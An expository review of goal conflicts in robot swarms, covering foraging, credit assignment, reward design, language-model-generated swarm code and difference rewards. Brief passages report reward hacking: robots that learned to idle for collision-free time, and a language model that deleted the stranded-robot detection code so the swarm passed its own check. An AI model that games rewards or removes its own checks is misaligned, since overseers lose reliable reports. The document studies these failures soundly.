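# Goal conflicts between a robot collective and its individual robots

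## Robot collectives and the goals of single robots

A robot collective is a group of robots that works towards one objective for the whole group, such as clearing a field of mines or keeping the packing stations of a warehouse supplied. The group acts only through its individual robots. Each robot acts on its own sensor readings, the software its makers installed and, if it learns, a reward that it measures for itself. Their combined behaviour may not achieve the group's objective. The cause may lie in a robot's information, reward, owner or hardware, and the remedy depends on the cause.

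Researchers have mostly studied the problem through foraging, a task they borrowed from ants. Winfield's *Foraging Robots* describes foraging as a cycle of four states: a robot searches for items, grabs one, carries it to a collection point (the "nest") and deposits it there, then starts searching again. Cleaning, harvesting, search and rescue, and land-mine clearance all follow the same cycle, as does order picking, in which warehouse robots fetch goods for customers' orders. *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* (Kaminka and Douchan, 2025) treats order picking as the commercially successful form of foraging; Amazon paid 775 million dollars for Kiva Systems, which built one such system.

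### The basic terms

"Collective" is the broad term, and it includes a fleet of warehouse vehicles controlled by one server. A swarm is a collective whose robots sense and communicate only locally and have no fixed leader. An example is a group of twenty small robots searching a floor for pucks, each able to detect only the robots nearest to it. Usage varies. Parker's *Multiple Mobile Robot Systems* contrasts swarms, whose members need to know very little about one another, with "intentionally cooperative" teams, whose members act on the state and abilities of their teammates.

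Whether a group's limits make it a swarm depends on its size and task. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* that even self-aware robots that had mastered language would form a swarm if communication delays forced them to coordinate locally. Actual swarm robots are far less capable. The popular research models that Shtossel and Kaminka (2026) list in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* have between 2 and 192 kilobytes of working memory.

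The collective objective measures the whole group's performance, which for foraging robots is usually the number of items collected per hour. An individual reward is the quantity that one robot measures and tries to maximise. One reward Shtossel and Kaminka use is the time a robot has spent working minus the time it has spent dealing with collisions. A policy is the rule that determines what a robot does based on what it observes, for example "if another robot blocks the way, reverse for two seconds".

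In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no robot can gain by changing only its own choice. Two robots that meet in a corridor and both keep to their right are in a Nash equilibrium, since either would cause a collision by switching sides alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. If the floor were smoother on the left, both robots would do better there, but keeping right would still be an equilibrium.

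### The doorway, and why the group's goal is hard to adopt

When foraging robots crowd at the nest, some are trying to get in with their items while others, having dropped theirs, are trying to get out. Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, uses this situation to show how a robot's reward can conflict with the group's objective. Ideally, the robots entering should back off and let the others leave, as people do at a lift. But backing off reduces a robot's working time, so a robot rewarded for its own working time does better by pushing forward. The swarm then collects fewer items, and the size of the loss depends on how many robots each push holds up.

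An obvious fix is to give every robot the collective objective as its reward. Kaminka argues that robots that each pursued this reward would reach a Nash equilibrium, and that this equilibrium would also be the best outcome for the group, because the individual and collective rewards would be the same. The corridor gives some reason for caution about whether the equilibrium would be the best outcome, since robots with a common reward can still settle into the worse of two equilibria. Kaminka himself counts multiple equilibria among the difficulties for robots that learn independently.

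In a swarm the repair fails earlier than that, because a robot cannot measure the collective objective. A forager can, at best, count the items in the nest while it is there, so it has no count to consult when another robot blocks its path in the field. Even if it had one, the count would not help much. If the total rose by three in the last minute, while twenty robots were searching, carrying and dodging each other, the robot could not tell from the total whether giving way had helped.

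The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each member of a group contributed to a joint result. According to Cazenille and colleagues, an exact solution is generally infeasible, even if an experimenter could replay the same episode as often as needed and remove any of the robots. Every subset of the group would need its own replay, and a group of twenty has more than a million subsets.

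A fixed rule for yielding does not solve this problem either. Whether an incoming forager should back off depends, as Kaminka notes, on whether it is holding an item, how close it is to depositing it, and what other robots are doing out of its sight. Designers therefore use a substitute that each robot can measure alone, such as time, and try to choose one that rises and falls with the group's objective. Cazenille and colleagues warn that even a slight misalignment can lead a whole swarm of learning robots to an equilibrium that is worse for the group than what it could have achieved.

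### Four ways to fail the collective

A robot can act against its collective's interests because it lacks information. For example, a forager may push into the nest past a robot coming out because it cannot see four more waiting behind that one to leave. The forager's reward may be sound. It would back off if it could see the queue or if the robot in front sent it a short message.

More information does not help a robot whose reward is misaligned, because it is already doing what the reward favours. Kaminka and Douchan examined an earlier misaligned reward, the effectiveness index, which tracks the share of a robot's time spent on collisions. Each robot could calculate it from its own clock, and in some settings it served the swarm well. But the robots often learned to cut their own collision time at the expense of others, and the swarm's performance fell, even though all the robots had the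 same designers and the same task and none was broken.

A robot can be misaligned with the collective without pushing other robots aside. Kaminka reports that robots sometimes "learned to move about doing essentially nothing". They were rewarded for time without collisions, on the assumption that an undisturbed robot is productive. But in those trials, the foraging program they returned to was ineffective.

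A misaligned reward is a mistake that the designer would want to correct, whereas a robot with a competing interest behaves as somebody intends. Kaminka and Douchan mention robots that different organisations build or deploy. Two firms might share a warehouse, each paid only for what its own robots deliver. A robot that pushed ahead of the other firm's robots at the doorway would then serve its owner well. Anyone who cares about the total delivered by both firms cannot simply rewrite that robot's reward, and has to offer its owner a reason to cooperate. Much less research exists on this case than on the others. Kaminka and Douchan say that almost all work on foraging swarms assumes full cooperation, and Cazenille and colleagues exclude self-interested robots as off-topic in a footnote.

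Finally, a robot may be faulty or compromised, so that its behaviour no longer follows from the reward and policy its designers gave it. Kaminka and Douchan give the everyday example of a warehouse robot that slows down as its battery drains. Even if a planner has computed perfect paths for the whole fleet, the slow robot will be in the wrong place when another one comes through. A robot whose software an intruder has altered also belongs in this category because the robot has departed from its specification, even though the intruder has interests too. Engineers call any robot that departs from its specification, through fault or malice, a Byzantine robot. The remedy is to repair it, exclude it or work around it.

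An observer often sees only a robot's behaviour, which may not be enough to make these distinctions. A robot that does not give way at the doorway may have a misaligned reward and have learned that pushing increases its reward, or its reverse gear may have failed. The motion is the same in both cases. An engineer with access to the robot could find the cause by changing the reward and letting the robot learn again, since a robot with no reverse gear will keep blocking the door whatever its reward is. A neighbouring robot cannot run that test because it has only its own sensors.

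Something similar has happened on public roads. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video of two driverless Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection while traffic built up behind one of them, until one turned right and broke the deadlock. The article gives no cause. Competition between owners is an unlikely explanation because both cars belonged to the same company, but the video is consistent with missing information, a badly weighted rule for giving way, or a malfunction.

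### Interference is not goal conflict

Robots with exactly the same goal can still disrupt each other's work by taking up space. Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus, in *A Study of Marginal Performance Properties in Robotic Groups*, call this interference and measure it as the time a robot spends dealing with actual or projected collisions, including replanning before them and recovering afterwards.

Simulations from the early 2000s put groups of 1 to 30 foraging robots on a field of about five metres by five with 40 pucks to collect, and counted the pucks delivered in nine minutes, averaged over a hundred trials. The groups differed in how their robots handled collisions. In one idealised group, the robots could drive straight through each other. Only this group kept delivering more pucks as robots were added over the whole range of sizes, though the gains shrank. Output in every other group reached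 a peak, then often fell steeply. Groups with more interference between robots delivered fewer pucks, with an average correlation of -0.95 between interference and output. Robots typically clashed over which should reach the home base first, and these clashes became more common as the groups grew, even though every robot was there to deliver the same pucks.

Later work has found the same pattern. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) adds that congestion can affect communication as well as movement, and *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) describes a critical swarm size beyond which adding robots can lower the swarm's overall performance. In Chicago, a resident filmed a similar jam of at least a dozen delivery robots from one company, Coco Robotics, stuck together on a pavement. According to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park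 goes viral*, the company said that several robots leaving their station had been sent on new routes at the same moment. If that account is right, none of the robots stood to benefit from the jam.

A goal conflict exists when a choice that raises one robot's reward lowers the collective objective, as pushing at the doorway does. The field's vocabulary can mislead, because Kaminka calls any impending collision a "conflict", whatever the robots' rewards. One way to identify a goal conflict is to check whether a robot would lose reward by doing what the group needs. The robot that backs off at the doorway loses reward. In the Chicago jam, staggered departures would presumably have suited every robot, so that jam was probably not a goal conflict.

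Interference often causes goal conflict, because some robot has to bear the burden of clearing the jam. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) describes this trade-off for robots exploring unknown ground. One robot's path can block others or duplicate what they have already sensed, while the danger on any path falls on the robot that takes it. Under the proposed rule, which comes from biologists' accounts of altruism in animals, a robot leaves its own best path when the benefit to the group outweighs the loss to itself. A robot that considers only its own losses will never do so. Widening the doorway would only hide that defect until the robots reached the next narrow place.

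### Three ways to settle what each robot does

In their 1990s survey *Cooperative Mobile Robotics*, Cao, Fukunaga and colleagues call the choice between centralised and decentralised control the most fundamental decision in designing a robot group. Under central command, one planner decides what every robot does, and at the doorway it would order the incoming robots to wait. In distributed computation, the robots use local information and messages to divide the work among themselves, so two robots meeting at the doorway might compare loads and let the fuller one through. In voting, each robot forms an opinion and the whole group adopts one option, as when the robots in *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* sample two sites and jointly pick the better one.

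## Stating the shared objective

Someone has to state what the group is for before a planner, an exchange of messages or a vote can settle what each robot does. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2022) explain in *Global-to-Local Design for Self-Organized Task Allocation in Swarms* that this is hard because engineers formulate requirements for the whole swarm but have to write control rules for the individual robot, which is known as the global-to-local problem. For example, "keep the packing stations supplied" is a requirement on a fleet, and no robot can execute it because a robot's program consists of lines such as "if the shelf ahead is free, lift it".

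With most machines, an engineer works out each part's job from the specification of the whole. *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (Birattari, Ligot and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is impossible in general for swarms, because nobody can specify at design time how the robots will interact. A few methods can do it for particular classes of mission under restrictive assumptions. Otherwise, as *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (Kuckling, 2023) notes, designers usually write a rule, watch what the group does and revise the rule, and the results depend heavily on the designer's skill.

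### What each kind of statement leaves out

Most automatic design methods need the objective as a number, such as items delivered per hour. A number lets designers rank any two swarms, but choosing it also settles trade-offs they may not have thought about. *SwarmCoDe* (2026), a system that designs mixed swarms in simulation, can maximise either performance within a budget of 8,000 dollars or performance relative to cost. Suppose that one swarm costs 8,000 dollars and delivers 100 items an hour, while a smaller one costs 3,000 dollars and delivers 60. The larger swarm scores higher on the first measure, but the smaller one scores higher on the second because it delivers 20 items an hour per thousand dollars, compared with 12.5 for the larger swarm.

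A score that measures the goal correctly may still be useless for finding a way to reach it. If a thousand randomly generated foraging programs all deliver nothing, they all score zero, and the search has no basis for preferring one over another. Kuckling calls this the bootstrapping problem. Designers get round it by rewarding intermediate steps, such as picking up a puck, but a swarm could then score well by picking up every puck and delivering none. Researchers call this kind of easily reached but inferior solution deception. Adjusting the score to avoid both problems, known as fitness engineering, requires the designer to know beforehand roughly what a good solution looks like.

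A formal property is a statement that is either true or false of the swarm, such as "with probability 0.95, all robots are in one cluster within ten minutes". In property-driven design, which Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues proposed in 2012, the engineer writes down these properties, builds a mathematical model of the whole swarm, checks the model against the properties and only then writes robot code to match it. The review *Swarm robotics* uses the term "swarm engineering" for the wider effort to replace trial and error with such systematic procedures. The check covers only the model, so the real swarm can still violate a property if, for example, a robot's wheel slips and the model doesn't account for slipping. A true-or-false property also doesn't distinguish a swarm that clusters in two minutes from one that takes nine, since both pass.

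In *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors*, Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on simulated runs to predict the group's score from what the individual robots were observing, then used it to find the observations that go with a high score. In their example, a swarm has to reach agreement, and the score is the largest fraction of robots that share an opinion. A robot can see only whether its neighbours agree with it, so each robot tries to reach a state in which they do. But if the swarm splits into two equal clusters that hold different opinions and are out of range of each other, every robot is in the desired state and the score is stuck at one half. Coppola and colleagues therefore use a second model, of how a robot moves between states, to check for conditions that could stop the swarm from reaching its goal.

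Users who can't put the objective into a formula may be able to show it. Kuckling lists experiments in which the demonstrations were recorded movements, videos or robot positions. In one, a learning method used example positions to produce aggregation, dispersion and sheltering behaviour for 20 e-pucks, small two-wheeled research robots. Coppola and colleagues object that demonstrations require designers to already know a good policy, which they usually don't. This objection is strong against copying movements but weaker when the user only has to place the robots where they should end up. In either case, the examples don't show which of their features matter. If the robots in every example gather at the north wall, the user may have wanted them together or at the wall, and the examples fit both goals.

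### Instructions in ordinary language

Since 2025, several groups have built systems in which a user describes the mission in plain words and a large language model writes the robots' code. (Language models that direct a fleet while it works belong under central command.) *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain of model calls. One extracts constraints from the instruction, such as a minimum distance between robots. Others list the skills the robots need, then write and review the code for each skill. The code runs first in simulation, where a model that can interpret video judges whether the task succeeded, and then on the robots.

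*Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) also turns mission descriptions into code, using a template that an expert has prepared. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich, 2025), a swarm requests new code when it gets stuck during a mission. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) translates commands into behaviour trees, which are branching plans built from a fixed list of permitted actions. In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), an operator demonstrates a hand gesture and describes how the robots should respond to it.

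| System | What counted as success | Result | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Numerical thresholds for each task | 81% of 1,000 simulated trials on ten tasks | Demonstrations |
| *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* | Mission completed as intended without human help | 100%, 93% and 87% for three levels of difficulty | Deployment is a separate research question |
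| Zhu and colleagues | All robots past the obstacles | 17 of 20 simulated trials, 34 robots each | One demonstration, 6 robots |
| Majeed and Majid | Output that the parser accepts | 72% without worked examples, 98% with two | None; simulator only |
| Nazzari and colleagues | Movement close to that of a hand-written program | 91.4% of 270 simulated trials | Two demonstrations, 4 and 6 robots |

These percentages aren't comparable because the systems were given different tests. Majeed and Majid, for example, measured only whether a plan would run, and they note that matching the form of a reference plan does not establish that the meaning is right. The evidence from real robots is also thin. Ji and colleagues' robots had no cameras and got information about their surroundings from an indoor positioning system. Nazzari and colleagues relied on external tracking and a base station that sent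 the motor commands, so neither demonstration shows that the generated code can cope with a robot's own sensors.

The amount of detail in a user's instructions affects whether the robots do what the user wants. Nazzari and colleagues' system always succeeded at simple movements, but when users asked for a new shape in medium or low detail, it produced the right behaviour in only 68.75% of trials. Ji and colleagues likewise found that ambiguous instructions caused more failures, though detailed ones did not guarantee success.

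*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper, argues for stating objectives in language because turning human intent into a numerical reward is "inherently lossy", while a phrase like "collaborate efficiently" carries a rich meaning that a language model can draw on. The argument has some merit, since nobody would write a formula for every kind of wasted effort. But the model still has to produce a formula or a program, so the loss occurs inside the model, where the user is less likely to notice it. In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025), a language model writes the reward function for a group of robots. The paper warns that if the model misunderstands the task at the start, it will be hard to correct the mistake by repeatedly revising the reward from test results without human help.

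Someone also has to decide how to check whether the robots did what the words meant, and automated tests use numerical criteria. Ji and colleagues told their system that the robots should "aggregate as quickly as possible and avoid colliding with each other". They counted the task as done if every robot was within a distance of 1 of its nearest neighbour. Six robots in three pairs, each pair in a different corner of the room, would pass that test, even if they had taken an hour and bumped into each other on the way.

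### Automatic off-line design

Birattari and colleagues define automatic off-line design as an optimisation problem that a computer solves before the robots reach the place where they will work. They illustrate this with an imaginary gardening business. A customer fills in a form describing the garden and the work it needs, and the business owner's computers design a behaviour for that job while she drives over. Nobody may adjust the design by hand. When she arrives, she uploads it to the robots and starts the swarm.

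The process starts with a mission, a simulator and a score for the whole group. The method's designer also fixes the kind of controller to search for, such as a neural network that connects sensors to wheels, or a state machine assembled from ready-made behaviours like "move towards the light". The optimiser then proposes a controller and copies it into every simulated robot, and the simulator runs the mission and returns one score for the group. The optimiser discards controllers with poor scores, and combines and randomly alters good ones to make the next candidates. When the computing budget runs out, the best controller is copied into the real robots.

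This procedure avoids the credit assignment problem because the score belongs to a controller that all the robots share and doesn't have to be divided among them. (Credit matters again when the robots differ, and SwarmCoDe scores designs by their marginal contribution.) The procedure also removes one source of goal conflict, since a forager designed this way has no reward of its own to protect at the doorway. If backing off helped the simulated group deliver more, the surviving controller backs off. The drawback is that the resulting behavior depends entirely on the score and the simulator.

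Designs often perform worse on real robots than in simulation because of the reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the world. In 2021, in one of the broader tests that Kuckling describes, Hasselmann and colleagues compared several ways of evolving neural networks for a swarm of 20 e-pucks. They tested them on five missions, including foraging and passing through a gate, both in simulation and on the physical robots. Kuckling concludes that the gap affects some methods more than others, so ranking them in simulation is not enough. Engineers have no standard way to adjust simulated results for the drop in performance. Birattari and colleagues list as an open question whether the drop can be predicted at all, and complain that many studies test only in simulation.

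Nazzari and colleagues measured one part of the gap separately. Three people used gestures to steer 50 simulated robots, first with perfect wheels and then with random errors of up to one and a half times each wheel's speed. With the errors, pushing a ball to a goal took the three operators 1.5, 2.0 and 2.3 times as long, because the ball slipped between robots and had to be fetched back. Times for getting through a maze, where there was no ball to lose, hardly changed, and two operators were slightly faster. These operators could correct errors as they arose, whereas an uploaded controller has to work without that help. Even so, the result suggests that the loss in performance depends on the mission as well as on the robots.

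### Composing a swarm from a target allocation

Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo start with controllers whose effects they already understand and look for the right mixture of them, rather than searching for one new controller. Nanowerk's *Teaching robots to be team players with nature* (2022) gives their example of a swarm that guards a building, with 80% of the robots inside by day and 30% inside by night.

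The user first describes the allocations that the swarm should adopt as a probability distribution, with one peak at 80% of the robots inside and another at 30%. An optimiser then chooses how many robots should run each controller type on the designer's list, so that the mixture's behaviour comes as close as possible to that distribution. *Population Coding* (2016), an earlier statement of the idea, says that the method applies to any controller that can be written as a finite-state machine, meaning a set of states with rules or probabilities for moving between them.

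The distribution matters because an average would not capture the objective. If day and night are equally long, the guards are inside 55% of the time on average, but a swarm that always kept 55% of its robots inside would match that average and still have the wrong number inside at every hour. Mixing different controllers does not help if each robot decides independently with fixed odds of being inside, because the number inside then clusters around a single value whatever the mix. To get two peaks, at least some of the robots have to react to one another or to something they all sense, such as daylight.

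When one fixed allocation is enough, a single controller can produce it. *Distributed Task Allocation in Homogeneous Swarms Using Language Measure Theory* (2021) treats each task as a state and gives all the robots the same probabilities of switching between tasks, chosen so that the swarm is guaranteed to converge to the target allocation. To keep 80% of the swarm inside the building, for example, each robot inside might have a 5% chance of leaving each minute, and each robot outside a 20% chance of entering. At the target, 4% of the swarm crosses in each direction every minute, so the allocation holds steady.

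The evidence for composing mixtures is narrower than the evidence for off-line design. *Population Coding* reports two case studies. Niess and Hamann (2019) extended the approach to construction robots in *Self-Organized Construction by Population Coding*, using evolution to choose controllers from a numbered list. In 2022 Dorigo wrote that the next step was to demonstrate a wider range of behaviours beyond task allocation. Designers also lose the freedom to program individual robots as they like, but he and his co-authors consider that loss worth accepting.

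### "Cover the area", measured three ways

"Cover the area" is an incomplete instruction, although it sounds complete. Suppose three robots have to cover a site of 100 square metres, made up of three halls of 30 square metres each and a storeroom of 10. Each robot sees all of the room it is in, takes one minute to move to any other room, and sees nothing on the way. One robot starts in each hall.

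If the measure is average coverage, the share of the floor in view averaged over time, the robots should never move. They see 90% of the floor, the most that three robots can see at once, so no robot ever looks into the storeroom.

Suppose the measure is the worst-covered spot, the share of time that the least-watched room is in view. Robots that stand still then score zero, so they should take turns leaving a room empty. If one robot moves into the empty room every 15 minutes, each room is out of view for 16 minutes in the hour and in view for 44, or 73% of the time. No schedule can beat 75%, because three robots share four rooms.

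If the measure is the time until every room has been visited once, one robot should go straight to the storeroom, and the job is finished after a minute. Nothing the robots do after that affects the score, so they could switch off.

| Behaviour in the first hour | Average floor in view | Least-watched room in view | Every room visited after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the halls | 90% | 0% | Never |
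| Rotate every 15 minutes | About 74% | 73% | 16 minutes |
| One robot goes to the storeroom and stays | 70% | 0% | 1 minute |

Each measure has a different winner, and the winner on one can be the worst on another. The rotating robots would suit a security firm, but the measure that favours them doesn't account for how long a room goes unwatched. Rotating only once a week would bring their score closer to 75%, because they would waste less time moving, yet it would leave each room unwatched for a week at a time. Designers sometimes say which of these meanings they intend. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) states that its objective is not single-pass coverage, as in mapping, where a return visit would count as an inefficiency. Guarding, by contrast, requires robots to return to the same rooms.

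Ji and colleagues' coverage task shows that a measure can poorly reflect the instruction it is meant to test. The robots are told to divide the environment into as many sections as there are robots and to move to the centres. To pass, the smallest upright rectangle containing all the robots must fill more than 80% of the area, and the distances between nearest neighbours must be nearly equal. Suppose three robots divide a square floor into three side-by-side strips. The centres of the strips lie on a line parallel to a wall, so the rectangle has no area and the robots fail even though they followed the instruction. If the robots instead stand in one corner, the middle and the opposite corner, the rectangle fills the whole floor and the distances are equal, so they pass with two corners empty. Ji and colleagues used the test only to score finished trials, so their robots had no incentive to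 exploit it. An optimiser given these measures as its objective might well settle on the diagonal.

### Who chooses the measure

In the gardening story the customer chooses the job, but "cut the grass" doesn't specify how to score the result. Whoever creates the design method has to decide whether an uneven lawn finished in an hour is better than an even one that takes two. In research, the same people usually set the mission, write the score and judge the result. Birattari and colleagues describe a common process in which the designer repeatedly runs the optimiser, looks at the behaviour, and adds or removes terms in the objective until the behaviour is satisfactory. Articles then tend to report only the final version. In such cases the real objective was the designer's judgement, and the published formula records what satisfied that judgement on one mission. *Visual Swarm Navigation via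 Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* is more open about this than most, and reports that its designers set the weights in their reward by trying alternatives in a pilot phase.

Nazzari and colleagues leave more of the decision to the user, who watches the generated behaviour in a simulator and can ask for changes before it runs on real robots. The user can catch faults that show up in the simulation, but is less likely to catch those that appear only in rare conditions or after the robots have worked for hours.

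Zhu and colleagues describe a swarm that, in some simulated trials, completed its mission but left some of its robots behind. The robots had to move forward in a square formation but had no code for avoiding obstacles. They organised themselves into a temporary hierarchy in which one robot, the "brain", gathered information from the rest. When the swarm got stuck, the brain sent a language model a description of the situation and asked it to improve the code. In 17 of 20 trials, the new code got every robot past the obstacles. In the other three, the language model had removed the mechanisms that let the brain detect when other robots were stuck. Some robots stayed behind while the rest completed the mission, and nothing triggered another request for help.

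The swarm passed the test it could still apply to itself, but the researchers counted these trials as failures because they timed success by the last robot to pass the last obstacle. The foragers that earned reward for avoiding collisions and learned to wander about are a purer example of the same fault, since they maximised exactly the number they had. The obstacle trials also show that a swarm can lose part of its measure while it is working. Zhu and colleagues suggest a stricter separation between code that the language model may rewrite and code that it may not, which would let a designer keep the check for stranded robots out of the model's reach.

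## Giving each robot a reward that serves the collective

Robots that keep learning while they work each need their own reward, unlike robots whose behavior is designed off-line. The designer has to choose a reward that each robot can measure on its own and that increases when the robot does what the group needs.

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) turned this into a general design question by asking which rewards produce a high score for a large system when every agent in it is good at earning whatever reward it has. (An agent is anything that learns which actions earn reward, so it may control a robot or an internet router.) They point out that a government passing antitrust laws can only add penalties to motives that people already have, whereas the designer decides the agents' entire "psychology". The designer therefore doesn't need auctions or similar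 devices to get agents to be honest about what they want. Two firms that share a warehouse don't have this freedom, because it depends on one designer setting all the rewards.

### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for an individual reward. The first, alignment, concerns what happens when one robot switches actions while the behaviour of all the others stays fixed. The robot's reward is aligned if it rises exactly when the switch raises the collective objective and falls exactly when the switch lowers that objective. Only the direction has to match, so a robot may gain 2 points for a change that brings the swarm 50 pucks.

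Rewards that add up to the collective objective are not necessarily aligned with it. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of rush-hour traffic, where each driver's reward is how quickly she reaches her destination and the collective objective is the sum of those rewards. Drivers who each try to arrive as quickly as possible jam the motorway, and the traffic as a whole would move better if signals on the slip roads made some of them wait.

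Perfect alignment doesn't guarantee the best collective outcome, because it only concerns changes by one robot at a time. Wolpert and Tumer prove that the Nash equilibria of an aligned system are local maxima of the collective objective, so a better outcome may exist elsewhere. Two robots that keep right in a corridor with a smoother left side are at such a local maximum, since they would have to switch sides together to gain anything. A robot in an aligned system can also raise the collective objective and its own reward while a neighbour's reward falls sharply.

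Learnability is how much a robot's reward changes when the robot changes its own action, divided by how much it changes when the other robots change theirs. Suppose a better way of yielding would bring the swarm one extra puck an hour, while the other robots' choices make the hourly total vary by about 20. A robot learning only from the total would have to try each way of yielding for about 800 hours before the expected difference was even as large as the typical error in its comparison. By then the other robots would have learned to behave differently, and the comparison would be out of date.

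In general, a reward can't be both perfectly learnable and perfectly aligned with the collective's objective. A perfectly learnable reward depends only on the robot's own behaviour, but the effect of that behaviour on the group usually depends on what the others are doing. In Wolpert and Tumer's smallest example, two agents each pick a number and the objective is the product of the two. Raising one number increases the product if the other is positive and decreases it if the other is negative, so a reward that ignores the other agent can't always favour changes that increase the product. Similarly, pushing in through the nest doorway does no harm when no robot is coming out.

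### Team, selfish and difference rewards

The simplest aligned reward is a team reward, which gives every robot the value of the collective objective. It is aligned by definition, but its learnability is poor. Tumer and Wolpert add in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003) that the noise gets worse as the group grows, because each new agent dilutes the effect of all the others on the team reward.

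A selfish reward, such as a forager's own working time, lets the robot quickly see the effect of its own actions, but it is misaligned with the collective's goal, as in the doorway example. Robots whose controllers evolve, rather than learn during their lifetime, can become selfish too.

The difference reward is the collective objective with the robot present minus the collective objective had it been absent:

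difference reward = G(all robots) − G(all robots except this one)

Here G is the collective objective. The second term leaves the robot out, so the robot's actions can't change it. When the robot switches actions, its difference reward therefore changes by exactly as much as G, which makes the reward aligned. The difference reward is easier to learn from than G because much of what the other robots contribute appears in both terms and cancels out. If three foragers work in separate fields and collect 10 pucks each, G is 30 and each robot's difference reward is 10. If the other two collect 15 each instead, G rises to 40, but the first robot's difference reward is still 10.

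Wolpert and Tumer named this reward the "Wonderful Life Utility", after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees the world as it would have been without him. It is one of a family of aligned rewards, each made by subtracting from G a quantity that the robot can't influence. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, the most learnable choice is to subtract the average of G over all the actions the robot might have taken. The robot then learns how much better it did than it would have done on average. That average can be hard to calculate, so designers often subtract the value G would have had without the robot instead.

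### A bar with 168 customers

Wolpert and Tumer compared the three kinds of reward on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which each of 168 simulated customers picks one night of the week to visit a bar. A night is dull if too few people come and unpleasant if too many do, so its score is highest with six customers. The collective objective is the sum of the seven nights' scores. The customers can't communicate. Each keeps an estimate of the reward for every night, updates the estimate for the night it just attended, and usually chooses a night with a high estimate.

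| Reward | What a customer received | Result, averaged over 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | An equal share of the score for its night | Poor, and worse as learning went on |
| Team | The sum of all seven scores | Best possible outcome after 6,500 weeks |
| Difference | Its night's score minus what the score would have been without it | Best possible outcome, more than 30 times sooner |

When only one night counted towards the objective, the team reward did better but still took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. The difference reward also needed less information, because a customer only had to know the attendance on its own night.

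In the best outcome, six nights have six customers each and the remaining 132 all go on the seventh, which is worthless. Under the selfish reward, a customer in the crowd would do better on one of the pleasant nights, so it leaves, and others do the same until every night has 24 customers. The total is then about 23% of the best possible value under the formula Wolpert and Tumer used for the scores. Game theorists call this ratio the price of anarchy. Under the difference reward, a customer that left the crowd to become the seventh on a pleasant night would lower that night's score from 2.21 to 2.18 and receive -0.03. Its reward for staying in the crowd is practically zero, so it stays. A forager that waits outside the nest while others leave is in a similar position.

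Experiments on other tasks also favoured the difference reward over the team reward. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (2003), gave each of 20 agents one item to place in a bin and scored the group on how few bins it used. After 200 steps, agents with a difference reward were using 3.32 bins on average, and 72% of their runs ended within one bin of the best result. Agents with the team reward used 7.84 bins on average, and none of their runs came that close. They also did worse than a conventional random search without learning, which used 6.00 bins, but the experimenters had tuned that search more carefully.

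The evidence on large groups is less favourable to the simple form that removes the agent. In Tumer and Wolpert's experiments, each of 100 to 1,000 agents decided whether to include one inaccurate instrument in a set. The aim was to make the included instruments' errors cancel out. More instruments offer more ways to do this, but only the agents whose reward subtracted the average over their own actions used them well. With 1,000 agents, they did up to twenty times better than a simple search. As the number of instruments grew, agents with the simple form improved only about as fast as random choice did.

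### What has to disappear with the robot

The argument for alignment holds only if the robot cannot influence the subtracted term. In practice, a designer has to guess which parts of the system to remove along with the robot, and a bad guess can reverse the incentive.

Wolpert and Tumer built a test case in which some customers were leaders, and each leader had two followers who always attended on the same night. Suppose a leader and its followers score 1 point on Tuesday and nothing on Monday, so the leader should pick Tuesday. The leader's difference reward is the actual score minus the score with only the leader moved to Monday and the followers left where they are. Suppose the scoring formula gives 2 points when the leader is on Monday and its followers are on Tuesday, a combination that can't occur. Picking Tuesday then earns the leader 1 − 2 = −1, and picking Monday earns it 0, so it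 learns to pick Monday. The error arises because the leader's choice determines which night its followers attend and therefore changes the subtracted score.

Wolpert and Tumer chose scores that made this mistake as harmful as possible, and performance began badly and got worse. They then had the system find, for each customer, the pair of other customers whose attendance correlated most closely with that customer's, and counted the pair as part of what that customer affected. When they switched this on after 500 weeks, the system soon reached the best possible outcome.

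If the designer's guess is roughly right, the agents can manage with poor information. Wolpert and Tumer also report simulations of data networks in which some routers had the shortest path for every packet but did not account for the congestion they caused. Routers with a difference reward and imperfect information about the network achieved significantly better overall throughput.

Researchers still use the method. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how well a group covers a set of landmarks by the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent, and credits each agent with the improvement due to its presence. Removing one agent at a time has a weakness here. If two robots stand beside the same landmark, removing either one changes almost nothing, so neither gets much credit there, although removing both would leave the landmark unattended.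 *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles more complex interactions by making such comparisons at several levels of cooperation at once. It still calls assigning credit from shared rewards "highly non-trivial", and gives the example of agents that move objects in a warehouse and receive only a collective reward.

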